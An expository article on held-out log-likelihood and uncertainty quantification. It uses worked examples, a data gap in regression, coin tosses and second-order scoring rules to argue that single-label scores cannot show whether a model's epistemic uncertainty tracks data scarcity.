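# Can held-out log-likelihood show that a model's uncertainty tracks data scarcity, and which tests can?

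## Predictive distributions, log-likelihood and two kinds of uncertainty

Held-out log-likelihood is the average log-probability that a trained model gives to outcomes it did not see in training. It is also called test log-likelihood or, with the sign reversed, negative log-likelihood. Researchers who build probabilistic models report it routinely, and many treat it as a measure of how good a model's uncertainty is. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025), for instance, leads its comparison of uncertainty methods with this score. People want a model with good uncertainty to be less sure where it has seen little data, but it is not obvious that the score measures this.

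In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) drew 80 training inputs from two intervals, −4 to −1 and 1 to 4, leaving a gap in the middle. The outcome at each input x was 0.1x³ plus random noise. They fitted a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units and tested it on 200 inputs drawn uniformly from −4 to 4. Such a network can take many shapes inside the gap and still fit the points on either side. Under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, the band of plausible outcomes widened in the gap. Several faster approximations gave a band that was too narrow there.

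In this case, the test score alone doesn't show which band the model has. The narrow bands scored about as well as the wide one, or better, even though about a quarter of the test inputs fall in the gap and so affect the score. An ordinary test set would help even less. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) points out that the standard regression benchmarks choose their test points at random from the full dataset. If the dataset has a gap, the test set has the same gap.

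### From parameters to a predictive distribution

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities a model gives to the possible outcomes at one input. For example, an image classifier gives a probability to each class, and a regression model usually gives the mean and variance of a Gaussian (a bell curve). We write q(y | x) for the predictive distribution of outcome y at input x.

Ordinary training produces one setting of the model's parameters θ, which for a neural network are its weights, and that setting alone fixes q. Bayesian methods keep many settings in play. They begin with a prior, a distribution over parameters that the modeller picks before seeing data, and update it on the training data D. The result is the posterior, π(θ | D), which puts most weight on settings that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. The posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions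 of all the settings by their posterior weight:

q(y | x) = ∫ q(y | x, θ) π(θ | D) dθ

Near the training points, the weight settings with substantial posterior probability make similar predictions. In the gap their predictions differ, so the averaged distribution is wider. For most neural networks, practitioners can't compute this integral exactly, so they average over a few samples from an approximate posterior, or over several separately trained networks (an ensemble). The approximation can lose the differences between predictions in the gap. Foong and colleagues studied a popular approximation that treats every weight as independent of the others. For a network to fit the outer points and still vary in the gap, a change in one weight has to offset a change in another, which independent weights cannot do.

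### The score and what it estimates

For N test pairs of input and outcome, held-out log-likelihood is

L = (1/N) Σₙ log q(yₙ | xₙ)

with natural logarithms throughout. A classifier that gave probability 0.8 to the class that occurred earns −0.22 for that example; one that gave it 0.01 earns −4.61. For continuous outcomes a density takes the place of the probability. If q is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

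log q(y | x) = −½ log(2πσ²) − (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term raises the score when the predicted band is narrow, and the second lowers it when the outcome is far from the mean. If the outcome is exactly at the mean, a model with σ = 0.5 scores −0.23 and one with σ = 1 scores −0.92. If the outcome is 2 units away, the first model scores −8.23 and the second −2.92. Foong and colleagues say the score is popular because it reflects both accuracy and uncertainty, since a method scores very poorly when it is both wrong and overconfident.

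What does L estimate? Take one input and let p be the true distribution of outcomes there. The model's expected score is the sum of p log q over the possible outcomes (an integral if they are continuous). Adding and subtracting p log p splits it in two:

E[log q] = Σ p log p − Σ p log(p/q) = −H(p) − KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy of the true distribution, measures how unpredictable the outcome is in itself and does not depend on the model. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The expected value of L, averaged over the test inputs, is therefore a constant minus the average KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's.

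A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.611. A model that gives heads probability 0.7 scores −0.611 on average, a model that gives it 0.5 scores −0.693, and the difference of 0.082 is the second model's KL divergence. For a fair coin, −0.693 is the best possible average score. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the entropy, but the difference between two models' scores on the same test data can be interpreted without it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) gives the identity in a form that also covers other losses: a model's expected loss equals its discrepancy from the reference distribution plus the dispersion in the data.

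### The case for the score

We don't know p outside simulations, so we can't compute the KL divergence directly. Held-out log-likelihood avoids this problem because it needs only test outcomes. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the test points are independent draws from the true distribution and the expected score is finite, L converges to its expected value as the test set grows, even when the model is badly wrong. For a finite test set, the paper gives a margin of error of 2s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the individual log scores. With s = 1 and 10,000 test points, the margin is 0.02.

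The KL identity implies that the score is also strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution achieves the best expected value. A forecaster therefore cannot expect to gain by reporting probabilities other than the ones they believe, which *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) summarizes as "honesty is the best policy". Accuracy is not strictly proper, since a two-class model that gives the right class a probability of 0.51 gets the same credit as one that gives it 0.99.

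Many other scores are strictly proper, but the log score is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the model gave to the outcome that happened. Suppose one model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, another gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the first class occurs. Their log scores are the same. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors over all the classes, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.32 for the second, because they divided the remaining 0.4 differently between the other two classes. According to *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process* (2026), a study of spatial point patterns, the log score is, under mild conditions, the only rule that is both strictly proper and local.

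Deshpande and colleagues accept all this when the goal is to predict new data of the same kind. That restriction matters when there is a gap in the data, because L converges to an average over inputs like those in the test set. Each region therefore counts in proportion to how often test inputs fall there. A region with no test inputs has no effect on the score, and a region with few has little effect unless the model is so overconfident there that a few misses worsen the score greatly.

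### Randomness and ignorance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces the two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might answer fifty-fifty to both. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the outcome, which more data about the coin would not remove. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because the person could remove it by checking a dictionary.

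They split epistemic uncertainty into two parts. A learner may be unsure which of its available functions is best, and more training data reduces that uncertainty. Or none of those functions may be right, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve, and more data from the same source will not correct the mismatch. Only the first part has much to do with data scarcity.

A single predictive distribution cannot separate the coin from the word, since it reads 0.5 in both cases. To separate them a model needs a second-order distribution, that is, a distribution over candidate predictive distributions. A posterior supplies one, because each parameter setting makes its own prediction. The usual way to split the uncertainty then works with entropies:

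H[average prediction] = average of H[each prediction] + I(y; θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions represents the aleatoric part, and I(y; θ), the mutual information between outcome and parameters, represents the epistemic part. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes I(y; θ) as the reduction in label uncertainty from knowing the parameters. The table shows this decomposition for two equally likely candidates, each with its own probability for "head".

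| Candidate probabilities | Average prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (the coin) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1 and 0 (the word) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

All three rows earn the same log score on any outcome, because the score uses only the average prediction.

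For regression, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives an ensemble's total variance as the average of the members' variances (aleatoric) plus the variance of their means (epistemic). Suppose three members each estimate the noise variance at 0.25. Near the training data, their means might be 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, which gives an epistemic part of 0.007 and a total of 0.257. In a gap in the data, the means might be 1, 2 and 3, which gives an epistemic part of 0.667 and a total of 0.917.

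These formulas are estimates, and mutual information has drawn much criticism. It can stay low when the candidates disagree but each is unsure. For example, it is only 0.020 when one candidate gives a probability of 0.6 and the other gives 0.4. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports another criticism, that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and uses a variance split for classification instead. For the middle row of the table, that split gives a total of 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic.

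Bickford Smith and colleagues raise the most serious objection to using mutual information to detect data scarcity. Mutual information is the model's own forecast of how much unlimited further data would reduce its entropy, although people often read it as the actual reduction. A model that has seen little data simulates future data poorly. They checked this in models simple enough for exact calculation, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, and found that the forecast could be far off when observations were few, so the measure is least dependable when data are scarce, which is what it is meant to detect.

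The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends partly on what is measured for each example. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds at once, explains this using a table of data. Adding rows (examples) can reduce epistemic uncertainty without changing aleatoric uncertainty. Adding columns (measurements per example) can reduce aleatoric uncertainty but tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, because there is more to learn.

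### Few examples, or none nearby

Data scarcity can mean too few examples overall to settle a prediction anywhere, or plenty of examples but none near the input in question. Kendall and Gal (2017) examined both in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* Their models' epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and it rose on images from unrelated datasets, while the aleatoric estimate stayed roughly constant in both cases. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn against treating that pattern as a general rule.

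The two situations call for different remedies. In the cubic example, another 10,000 points from the outer stretches would reduce uncertainty about the curve there but leave the middle nearly as uncertain as before. But someone who knew that the curve was a cubic polynomial could work out its four coefficients from the outer points alone and would have little reason for doubt in the gap, whereas with a flexible network there is much more reason for doubt. So the right amount of uncertainty in a gap always depends on what the model assumes about how inputs relate to each other.

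If a model's uncertainty tracks data scarcity, it should at least be higher at inputs with few training examples nearby than at inputs with many, and it should fall as examples are added. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) formalizes the second requirement and proves that mutual information meets it in expectation over new samples, so particular samples may still raise it. Approximate methods can violate this requirement. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Below about a thousand training images, epistemic uncertainty rose as they added data.

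A model can pass both tests and still have uncertainty of the wrong size. Dividing every epistemic estimate by ten preserves the ordering of inputs and the downward trend, but makes the bands far too narrow. Checking the size requires an outside standard. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proposes one, a condition under which the aleatoric estimate at an input equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over a group of inputs that includes it.

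Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence turn out right. Interval coverage is the share of test outcomes that fall inside a model's predictive intervals, which should be 95% for 95% intervals. Both are usually averages, which can hide poor results in a gap in the training data. If a quarter of the test inputs lie in the gap, intervals that contain every outcome outside it but only 80% of those inside still have 95% coverage overall.

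Regret is the excess expected loss of a model's prediction over the best possible prediction at the same input. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) define it as the quantity an epistemic estimate should identify. They note that for an exact Bayesian model under log loss, mutual information is the expected regret under the model's own posterior. The true regret under log loss is KL(p ‖ q) at that input, and held-out log-likelihood includes the average of this term over inputs. Recovering the regret at one input from that average, for example at x = 0 in the middle of the gap, would require knowing the true distribution there, and a single test label is only one draw from it.

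## What the log score rewards where training data is missing

Suppose an input lies in a gap in the training data and the true outcomes there follow a Gaussian with mean f and noise variance s². A model predicts a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, so its mean is off by b = μ − f. This error is fixed once training ends, but it can be observed only in a simulation. The variance that gives the best log score depends on b, which can be much smaller or larger than the error the model should have allowed for.

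### The variance that scores best

Around the model's mean, the squared distance to the outcome averages s² + b². The noise contributes s² and the error in the mean contributes b². Putting this into the Gaussian log-density gives the model's expected score at that input:

E[log q] = −½ log(2πv) − (s² + b²) / (2v)

A larger v makes the first term worse and the second term better. The derivative with respect to v is

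−1/(2v) + (s² + b²) / (2v²)

which is positive when v is below s² + b² and negative when v is above it. The expected score is therefore highest at v = s² + b².

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derive the same result for training. Many regression networks output a mean and a variance, and learn both by maximizing the Gaussian log-likelihood. With the mean held fixed, the best single variance is the average squared residual, which is the noise variance plus the mean squared error of the predicted mean. Users then read this variance as noise, although part of it is the model's error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, state the result for each input and found that ensembles of networks could overestimate the noise and underestimate epistemic uncertainty in the same place. A gap has no training residuals, so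 training does not move v towards s² + b² there. The network extrapolates its variance into the gap, and the formula matters only when someone scores test outcomes from there.

The variance s² + b² is best in hindsight, but no modeller can deliberately set v to it, because anyone who knew b would correct the mean instead. A modeller can use the training data to estimate how large b might plausibly be. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) gives the corresponding formula for the variance that is best on average over the possibilities the data leave open. This variance is the sum of the noise variance, the posterior variance of the true mean, and the squared distance between the model's mean and the posterior mean. The last term is zero for a model that predicts the posterior mean, so the best variance for that model to predict in advance is s² plus the posterior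 variance.

### Two models in one gap

Suppose that in the gap, the noise variance is 1 and the true mean has a posterior variance of 4. Models A and B both predict the posterior mean. Model A includes no epistemic uncertainty and predicts a variance of 1, while Model B includes the correct amount and predicts 5. Their expected scores depend on how far the shared prediction is from the true mean.

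| Error in the mean, b | Model A (variance 1) | Model B (variance 5) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.42 | −1.82 | A, by 0.40 |
| 1 | −1.919 | −1.924 | A, by 0.005 |
| 2 | −3.42 | −2.22 | B, by 1.20 |
| 4 | −9.42 | −3.42 | B, by 6.00 |

Model A is falsely confident in every row, but it scores better whenever |b| is below about 1.006. If b comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, this happens in about 38% of draws. Model B still scores better by 1.20 on average, the same as in the row for b = 2, because the scores depend on b only through b², which averages 4.

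Another proper score would have the same problem. When b is 0, model A predicts the true distribution, which gets the best expected value under every strictly proper score.

The log score does at least penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. At b = 0 the best variance is 1, so model B's is five times too large, and the penalty is 0.40. At b = 2 the best variance is 5, so model A's is five times too small, and the penalty is 1.20. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that this asymmetry holds for normal forecasts in general. With the mean correct, the penalty is 0.153 for halving the variance and 0.097 for doubling it. They also prove that the continuous ranked probability score, a popular alternative for numerical outcomes, penalizes underconfidence more heavily.

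A model that overstates its uncertainty can also score higher than the correct one. Suppose model C predicts a variance of 17, as if the epistemic variance were 16 instead of 4. At b = 4 it scores −2.84 against model B's −3.42, and it beats model B whenever |b| exceeds about 2.77, which happens in about 17% of draws. Model B, which has the correct uncertainty, therefore has the best expected score of the three models in only about 45% of draws.

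The reason to prefer model B is that it does better on average. *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback-Leibler loss* (George, Liang and Xu, 2006) cites a theorem by Aitchison that the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the prior and the data. Aitchison also compared two ways to predict a new normal outcome from a noisy estimate of its mean: using the noise variance alone, as model A does, or adding the variance of the estimate, as model B does. The second has the lower divergence averaged over possible datasets, whatever the true mean is. With the variances used here, the average divergences are 2.00 for model A and 0.80 for model B. Neither result guarantees a lower divergence on any single dataset.

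### More test points share the same error

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of each model's score in the gap, but it does not change b. All the test points there go through the same trained model, and if its mean is 2 too high at one input, it is probably close to 2 too high at the inputs nearby. Treating b as constant across the gap, model A's average lead over model B converges to

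0.405 − 0.4b²

as the number of test points grows. If b happens to be 0, model A's measured lead is 0.40 with a margin of error of 0.11 after 100 gap points, and with a margin of 0.011 after 10,000. The extra data make it ever clearer that model A predicts better in this gap, which is true, but they are no evidence that its confidence was justified.

Across new problems, each with its own b, model A's lead has a standard deviation of 2.83 with one test point per gap, 2.27 with 100, and 2.26 with unlimited test points. With 100 or more test points, nearly all the variation comes from b, so a dataset with one gap gives roughly one independent draw, however many test points it contains.

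Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, make the same point about intervals using a line through the origin, y = ax plus noise. Suppose a method produces perfect 95% confidence intervals for the slope a. If the interval from one dataset contains the true slope, the band around the fitted line contains the true line at every input; otherwise, the band misses it everywhere except the origin. The coverage of the true line measured on that dataset is therefore 100% or 0%, even though the method is exactly right.

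Prediction intervals, which also allow for noise, vary less but still considerably. Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a straight line to 25 points, built 80% prediction intervals using standard theory, and checked them on 500 test outcomes. Over 500 repetitions, the share of outcomes inside the intervals ranged from 0.58 to 0.92. The finite test set accounts for only about 0.04 either way, so most of that range comes from which 25 training points the simulation drew.

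Repeated random splits of one dataset are a poor substitute for new problems. In a widely used benchmark procedure that Hernández-Lobato and Adams introduced in 2015, researchers train on a random 90% of the data, test on the rest, and repeat this 20 times. Any two training sets share about 90% of their examples, so a region with little data in one split usually has little in the others, and the errors there are likely to be similar across splits.

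Adding independent problems does help. If each problem has enough test points to measure its score precisely, the probability that model A has the better average falls as follows.

| Independent problems | Probability that model A wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 1% |

As the number of problems grows, model B's average lead converges to 1.20, the KL divergence from model B's distribution to model A's. The average therefore measures how far model A is from the correct posterior predictive distribution. Researchers can generate many such problems artificially. A real dataset with many separate sparse regions can also supply several, provided the model's errors in those regions are largely unrelated.

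### The gap's share of the test set

The comparison so far has used only test points inside the gap, but a reported score averages over the whole test set, and the gap may be a small part of it. Suppose 1% of test points fall in the gap and models A and B make identical predictions everywhere else. The difference between their overall scores is 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004 in favour of model A if b is 0, and 0.01 × 1.20 = 0.012 in favour of model B if b is 2. If no test points fall in the gap, the difference is zero, whatever the two models predict there.

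Differences this small are easy to miss. Deshpande and colleagues count one model as better only if the margins of error around the two scores do not overlap. With the margin of 0.02 calculated earlier for 10,000 test points, the scores would have to differ by more than 0.04. Meeting that rule would take about 110,000 test points at b = 2 and nearly a million at b = 0. Subtracting the two models' scores on each outcome is much more sensitive, because identical predictions outside the gap cancel. With 10,000 test points, the margin on the difference is about 0.004 at b = 2 and 0.001 at b = 0. An evaluator could then detect the difference, but its sign would still depend on b.

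However, competing models rarely agree everywhere outside the gap, and small differences in the well-covered region can outweigh large ones in the gap. In the case where b is 2, model B would lose its entire advantage if it overestimated the noise variance by about a quarter on the other 99% of test points. The overall score would then give no reason to prefer the model with the correct uncertainty in the gap.

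Average calibration and coverage share this weakness. At b = 2, model A's 95% intervals contain only 48% of outcomes in the gap. With 1% of test points there and 95% coverage elsewhere, overall coverage is still 94.5%. Sluijterman and colleagues distinguish this marginal coverage, averaged over inputs, from pointwise coverage, which must be right at each input. Their example is a weather forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the outcome 85% of the time in winter and 95% of the time in summer.

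Scoring the gap separately would solve the weighting problem, but the score would still depend on a single draw of b. At b = 0, model A's 95% intervals cover exactly 95% of outcomes in the gap, while model B's cover more than 99.9% and look far too wide. Averaged over the possible values of b, coverage is 95% for model B and only 62% for model A.

### Score differences as differences in regret

When two models face the same test distribution, the entropy term in their expected log scores cancels, which leaves only their regrets under log loss:

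E[L for A] − E[L for B] = average regret of B − average regret of A

For the two models in the gap,

regret of A = b²/2

regret of B = 0.405 + 0.1b²

When b = 0, the regret is 0 for Model A and 0.40 for Model B. When b = 2, it is 2.00 for Model A and 0.80 for Model B. In both cases, the difference in regret between the models matches the difference in their scores. Model B's estimate of its regret is the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown mean, which is ½ log 5 = 0.80 in both cases. This equals the average regret over all the values b might take, but the actual regret at b = 0 is only half as large. Model A's estimate of its regret is always zero.

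Regret measures how far a model is from the truth, but checking a Bayesian approximation requires comparing it with the exact posterior. Deshpande and colleagues stress that these comparisons differ even when the model's assumptions are correct. In the gap, the truth has variance 1 around f, the exact posterior predictive distribution has variance 5 around μ, and model A has variance 1 around μ. Model A's divergence from the exact predictive distribution is 1.20 whatever b is, while its divergence from the truth can be any value from zero up. Deshpande and colleagues expect the two comparisons to agree when the model is correct and there is enough training data, because the exact predictive distribution then approaches the truth. By the same reasoning, they can disagree most when data is scarce, which is when epistemic uncertainty matters most.

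A difference in average regret also doesn't show where the regret occurs. A model with a regret of 2 on 1% of test points and none elsewhere has an average regret of 0.02, and so does a model with a regret of 0.02 at every input. They earn the same expected score, although only the first has a serious problem.

The log score also doesn't show whether a model's epistemic uncertainty is high in the right places. Suppose a model predicts a total variance of 5 in each of two regions, and correctly attributes 1 to noise and 4 to lack of knowledge in the first, but all 5 to noise in the second. If these attributions were swapped while the means and totals stayed the same, the model would lead a user to collect data in the wrong region, but it would make the same predictions and earn the same log score on every outcome. Its coverage would not change either. Sluijterman and colleagues point out that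 both measures depend only on the total, so a good estimate of the noise can compensate for a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Paplhám and colleagues therefore evaluate the average regret, which is a property of the predictions, separately from how well the uncertainty estimates rank inputs from low regret to high. The log score is relevant only to the average regret. They score the ranking on a scale where 0 is the best possible ranking and 1 is what a random ranking would achieve.

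### When the score exposes false confidence

Held-out log-likelihood can expose false confidence if test points cover the gap and the model's mean is wrong there by enough. For two models with the same mean and predicted variances v₁ < v₂, the wider prediction has the better expected score when

s² + b² > v₁v₂ log(v₂/v₁) / (v₂ − v₁)

For variances of 1 and 5, the right-hand side is 2.01, which gives the threshold of about 1.006 for |b|. Both regression tasks in Yao and colleagues' study had test points in the sparse region, but only the cubic example met the second condition. Its mean was accurate in the gap, and an approximation with too narrow a band scored −0.25, against −0.42 for the accurate reference. In the other task, most of the fast approximations had poor means in the sparse region, and their overconfidence there greatly lowered their scores.

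A large enough error shows up even in an overall score. Model A's regret grows with the square of b, so with 1% of test points in the gap it loses 0.1 overall when b is about 4.5 and 0.5 when b is 10. A very poor score is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, although the cause might be the mean, the noise estimate or the epistemic uncertainty. A good score is much weaker evidence that the uncertainty is right, because an accurate mean can also produce one. Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network at prediction time, matched or beat two earlier methods on log-likelihood on all ten standard regression datasets. But it also had the lowest root mean squared error on nine of them, so, as Sluijterman and colleagues note, it was unclear whether its uncertainty estimates were any better.

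How much this matters depends on what the model is for. If b is 0 and nobody will ever retrain the model or use it for another problem, model A gives the better predictions in the gap. Sluijterman and colleagues contrast stock prices, where only the observed price counts, with a physicist's measurement of a constant, where the uncertainty of the estimate is part of the result. The physicist needs an interval that would be wide enough across repeated experiments, and a single experiment in which a narrow interval happened to contain the true value does not show that the interval is wide enough.

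## One label per input and several labels per input

Suppose a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and nobody has looked at it. The right forecast for a single toss is 0.5, just as it is for a fair coin, and both forecasts get the same log score, although the uncertainty is epistemic for the trick coin and aleatoric for the fair coin.

Tossing the same coin twice can distinguish a fair coin from the trick coin. The fair coin produces each of the four possible sequences with probability 1/4. The trick coin produces two heads or two tails, with probability 1/2 each, so a mixed pair rules it out. A matching pair is weaker evidence because a fair coin also produces matching pairs half the time, but if ten fair coins are tossed twice each, the chance that all ten pairs match is only about one in a thousand.

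Both tosses have to come from the same coin. If someone tosses every coin in a large box once, about half land heads, whether the box holds fair coins or trick coins. Most machine-learning datasets have only one label per input, which is like tossing each coin once.

### Scoring a second-order distribution with one label

The right second-order distribution for the fair coin puts all its weight on a heads probability of 0.5. For the trick coin, it puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1. A model could report such a distribution for every input, and developers would like a loss function that is lowest when the report is right. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that the losses proposed for this purpose give no incentive to report epistemic uncertainty faithfully. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), they extended this result to a much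 larger class of losses.

A second-order loss L₂(R, y) compares a reported second-order distribution R with one observed label y. Let Q be the forecaster's actual belief, which is also a distribution over candidate label distributions p. There is no true second-order distribution to use in its place, because each input has just one true p. The forecaster's expected loss is

S₂(R, Q) = average over p from Q of [ Σ p(y) L₂(R, y) ]

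where the sum runs over the possible labels. Bengs and colleagues call S₂ a second-order scoring rule. It is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, R = Q, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss.

The loss L₂(R, y) does not depend on p, so the average over p applies only to p(y):

S₂(R, Q) = Σ p̄(y) L₂(R, y)

Here p̄(y) is the mean of p(y) under Q. The expected loss therefore depends on the belief only through its mean. Both coins have a mean of 0.5, so for both of them the expected loss of a report R is

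½ L₂(R, heads) + ½ L₂(R, tails)

Under a strictly proper rule, the fair-coin report would have a lower expected loss than the trick-coin report when the coin is fair, and a higher one when it is the trick coin. But each report has the same expected loss in both cases, so there is no strictly proper second-order scoring rule for single labels.

This argument assumes only that the loss depends on the report and one label, and that the label is drawn from p. The classification theorem of Bengs and colleagues has more conditions and covers two kinds of loss. The first kind varies almost continuously with the report and is always lower for the report with the higher mean probability for the observed label. The second kind is sometimes lower for a report with a lower mean probability for that label, as can happen when the loss penalizes concentrated reports. This second kind must also penalize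 errors on different classes roughly alike.

The theorem as stated is too strong, because it rules out such losses being even proper. With two classes, the squared error of the mean probability meets the first set of conditions and is proper. An honest report achieves the best expected loss, but so does every other report with the same mean. We can safely conclude only that no such loss is strictly proper. Bengs and colleagues write that their results do not completely exclude a suitable loss.

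Models may still have good epistemic uncertainty despite the impossibility result, because the spread of a Bayesian posterior can be obtained without scoring it against single labels. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning at this level has to be Bayesian, so the amount of uncertainty will depend partly on the choice of prior. The result also applies only to labels scored one at a time, and does not cover the additional information in a joint prediction for several inputs.

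Analysts often treat nearby inputs as if they were repeats of one input. Bengs and colleagues point out that decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods do this explicitly, by assuming that label probabilities are constant within a small region. Where the assumption holds, the labels of two neighbouring test inputs can be treated as two labels drawn for the same input. In a gap in the training data, there are no training labels to check the assumption against.

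### Losses that set the uncertainty themselves

Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output a second-order distribution. For two classes this is usually a beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/(a + b). The sum a + b acts like a count of past observations, so a larger sum gives a narrower distribution.

Several of these methods take an ordinary loss and average it over the reported distribution. Write y = 1 for heads and y = 0 for tails, and let m and v be the mean and variance of the reported distribution. For squared error, the averaged loss is

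average of (y − p)² = (y − m)² + v

The variance v is added to the loss, so the loss is lowest when v is zero. Suppose a coin has landed heads once and tails once. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would report a beta distribution with a = b = 2, whose loss is 0.30. A report with a = b = 100 expresses far more certainty than two tosses can justify, yet its loss is only 0.251. Bengs and colleagues show that the same happens with any convex loss, and that the loss is lowest at full certainty whatever the sample size.

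To prevent this, developers often add a penalty of λ times the KL divergence between the reported distribution and a uniform one. The choice of λ then determines the spread. Suppose one input has N training labels, a fraction f of them heads, and the ordinary loss is log loss. The average training loss is lowest at

a = 1 + f/λ  and  b = 1 + (1 − f)/λ

so that a + b = 2 + 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the report claims as much certainty as ten observations would justify, whether N is 10 or 10,000. The Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior has a + b = 2 + N, so the two agree only when λ = 1/N. A single λ cannot meet this condition in both a well-covered region and a sparse one. In a gap, the network simply extrapolates the spread, as it does a predicted noise variance.

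Some evaluation metrics have the same weakness. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, convert each model's output to a set of candidate distributions and score it by

distance from the label to the nearest corner of the set + λ × imprecision of the set

For a coin, a set containing only the probability 0.5 is at a distance of 0.693 from either label and has no imprecision, so its score is 0.693. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 has a distance of zero, because one of its corners always matches the label, and an imprecision of 0.693, so its score is 0.693λ. Lower scores are better, so the wide set ranks first for both coins if λ is below 1, and the narrow set ranks first for both if λ is above 1. Manchingal and colleagues intend users to choose λ according to how much precision their application needs. That is a reasonable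 way to express a preference, but the resulting ranking is not evidence that a model's uncertainty tracks data scarcity.

### What a second label adds

A loss that uses two labels from the same input can depend on more than the mean. The probability that both tosses land heads is the average of p², which gives the variance of p:

variance of p = P(both heads) − P(heads)²

This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the trick coin. If a model reports a probability for each possible pair, the ordinary log score on pairs is strictly proper for those probabilities, so it rewards the right mean and variance, but not the whole second-order distribution.

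More labels per input reveal more about how p is distributed. Suppose p is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability in one case, and is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.18, 0.64 and 0.18 in another. In both cases, two tosses agree 68% of the time and three tosses all agree 52% of the time. The cases first differ at four tosses, which all agree about 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second.

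Repeated outcomes also help with the regression problem of the previous section, where a model's mean μ was wrong by b and the noise variance was s². With one outcome per input, the squared residual averages s² + b², and nothing separates the two parts. With two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ at the same input,

(y₁ − μ)(y₂ − μ) averages b²

½(y₁ − y₂)² averages s²

An evaluator can therefore measure the model's actual error in the gap, but can't tell from one gap whether the model should have expected an error of that size, because one gap still provides only one draw of b.

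### Pairs of tosses and the amount of data

Pairs also show how a model's uncertainty should change as data accumulates. Suppose a forecaster starts with a uniform prior over a coin's heads probability p and then sees n tosses, half of them heads. The posterior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1 + n/2. Its mean is 1/2 and its variance is 1/(4(n + 3)). The probability that the next two tosses agree is the average of p² + (1 − p)², which for a mean of 1/2 equals 1/2 plus twice the variance:

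P(agree) = 1/2 + 1/(2(n + 3))

| Past tosses, n | P(heads) on the next toss | P(next two tosses agree) | Variance of p | Coins needed for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 (0.667) | 0.083 | 36 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/5 (0.600) | 0.050 | 100 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 7/13 (0.538) | 0.019 | 676 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 52/103 (0.505) | 0.002 | about 42,000 |

The forecast for one toss never changes, so the log score on single tosses cannot distinguish a forecaster who has seen 100 tosses from one who has seen none. The probability that two tosses match, which equals the probability of a second head after a first, moves steadily towards 1/2 as the forecaster sees more tosses. With no past tosses, one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, while after 100 tosses it barely changes that probability.

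The last column gives approximately how many different coins with the same history must each be tossed twice more for the margin of error on the observed agreement rate to shrink to the excess over 1/2. This number is 4(n + 3)², so a forecaster who falsely treats every coin as exactly fair is easiest to catch when there is little data.

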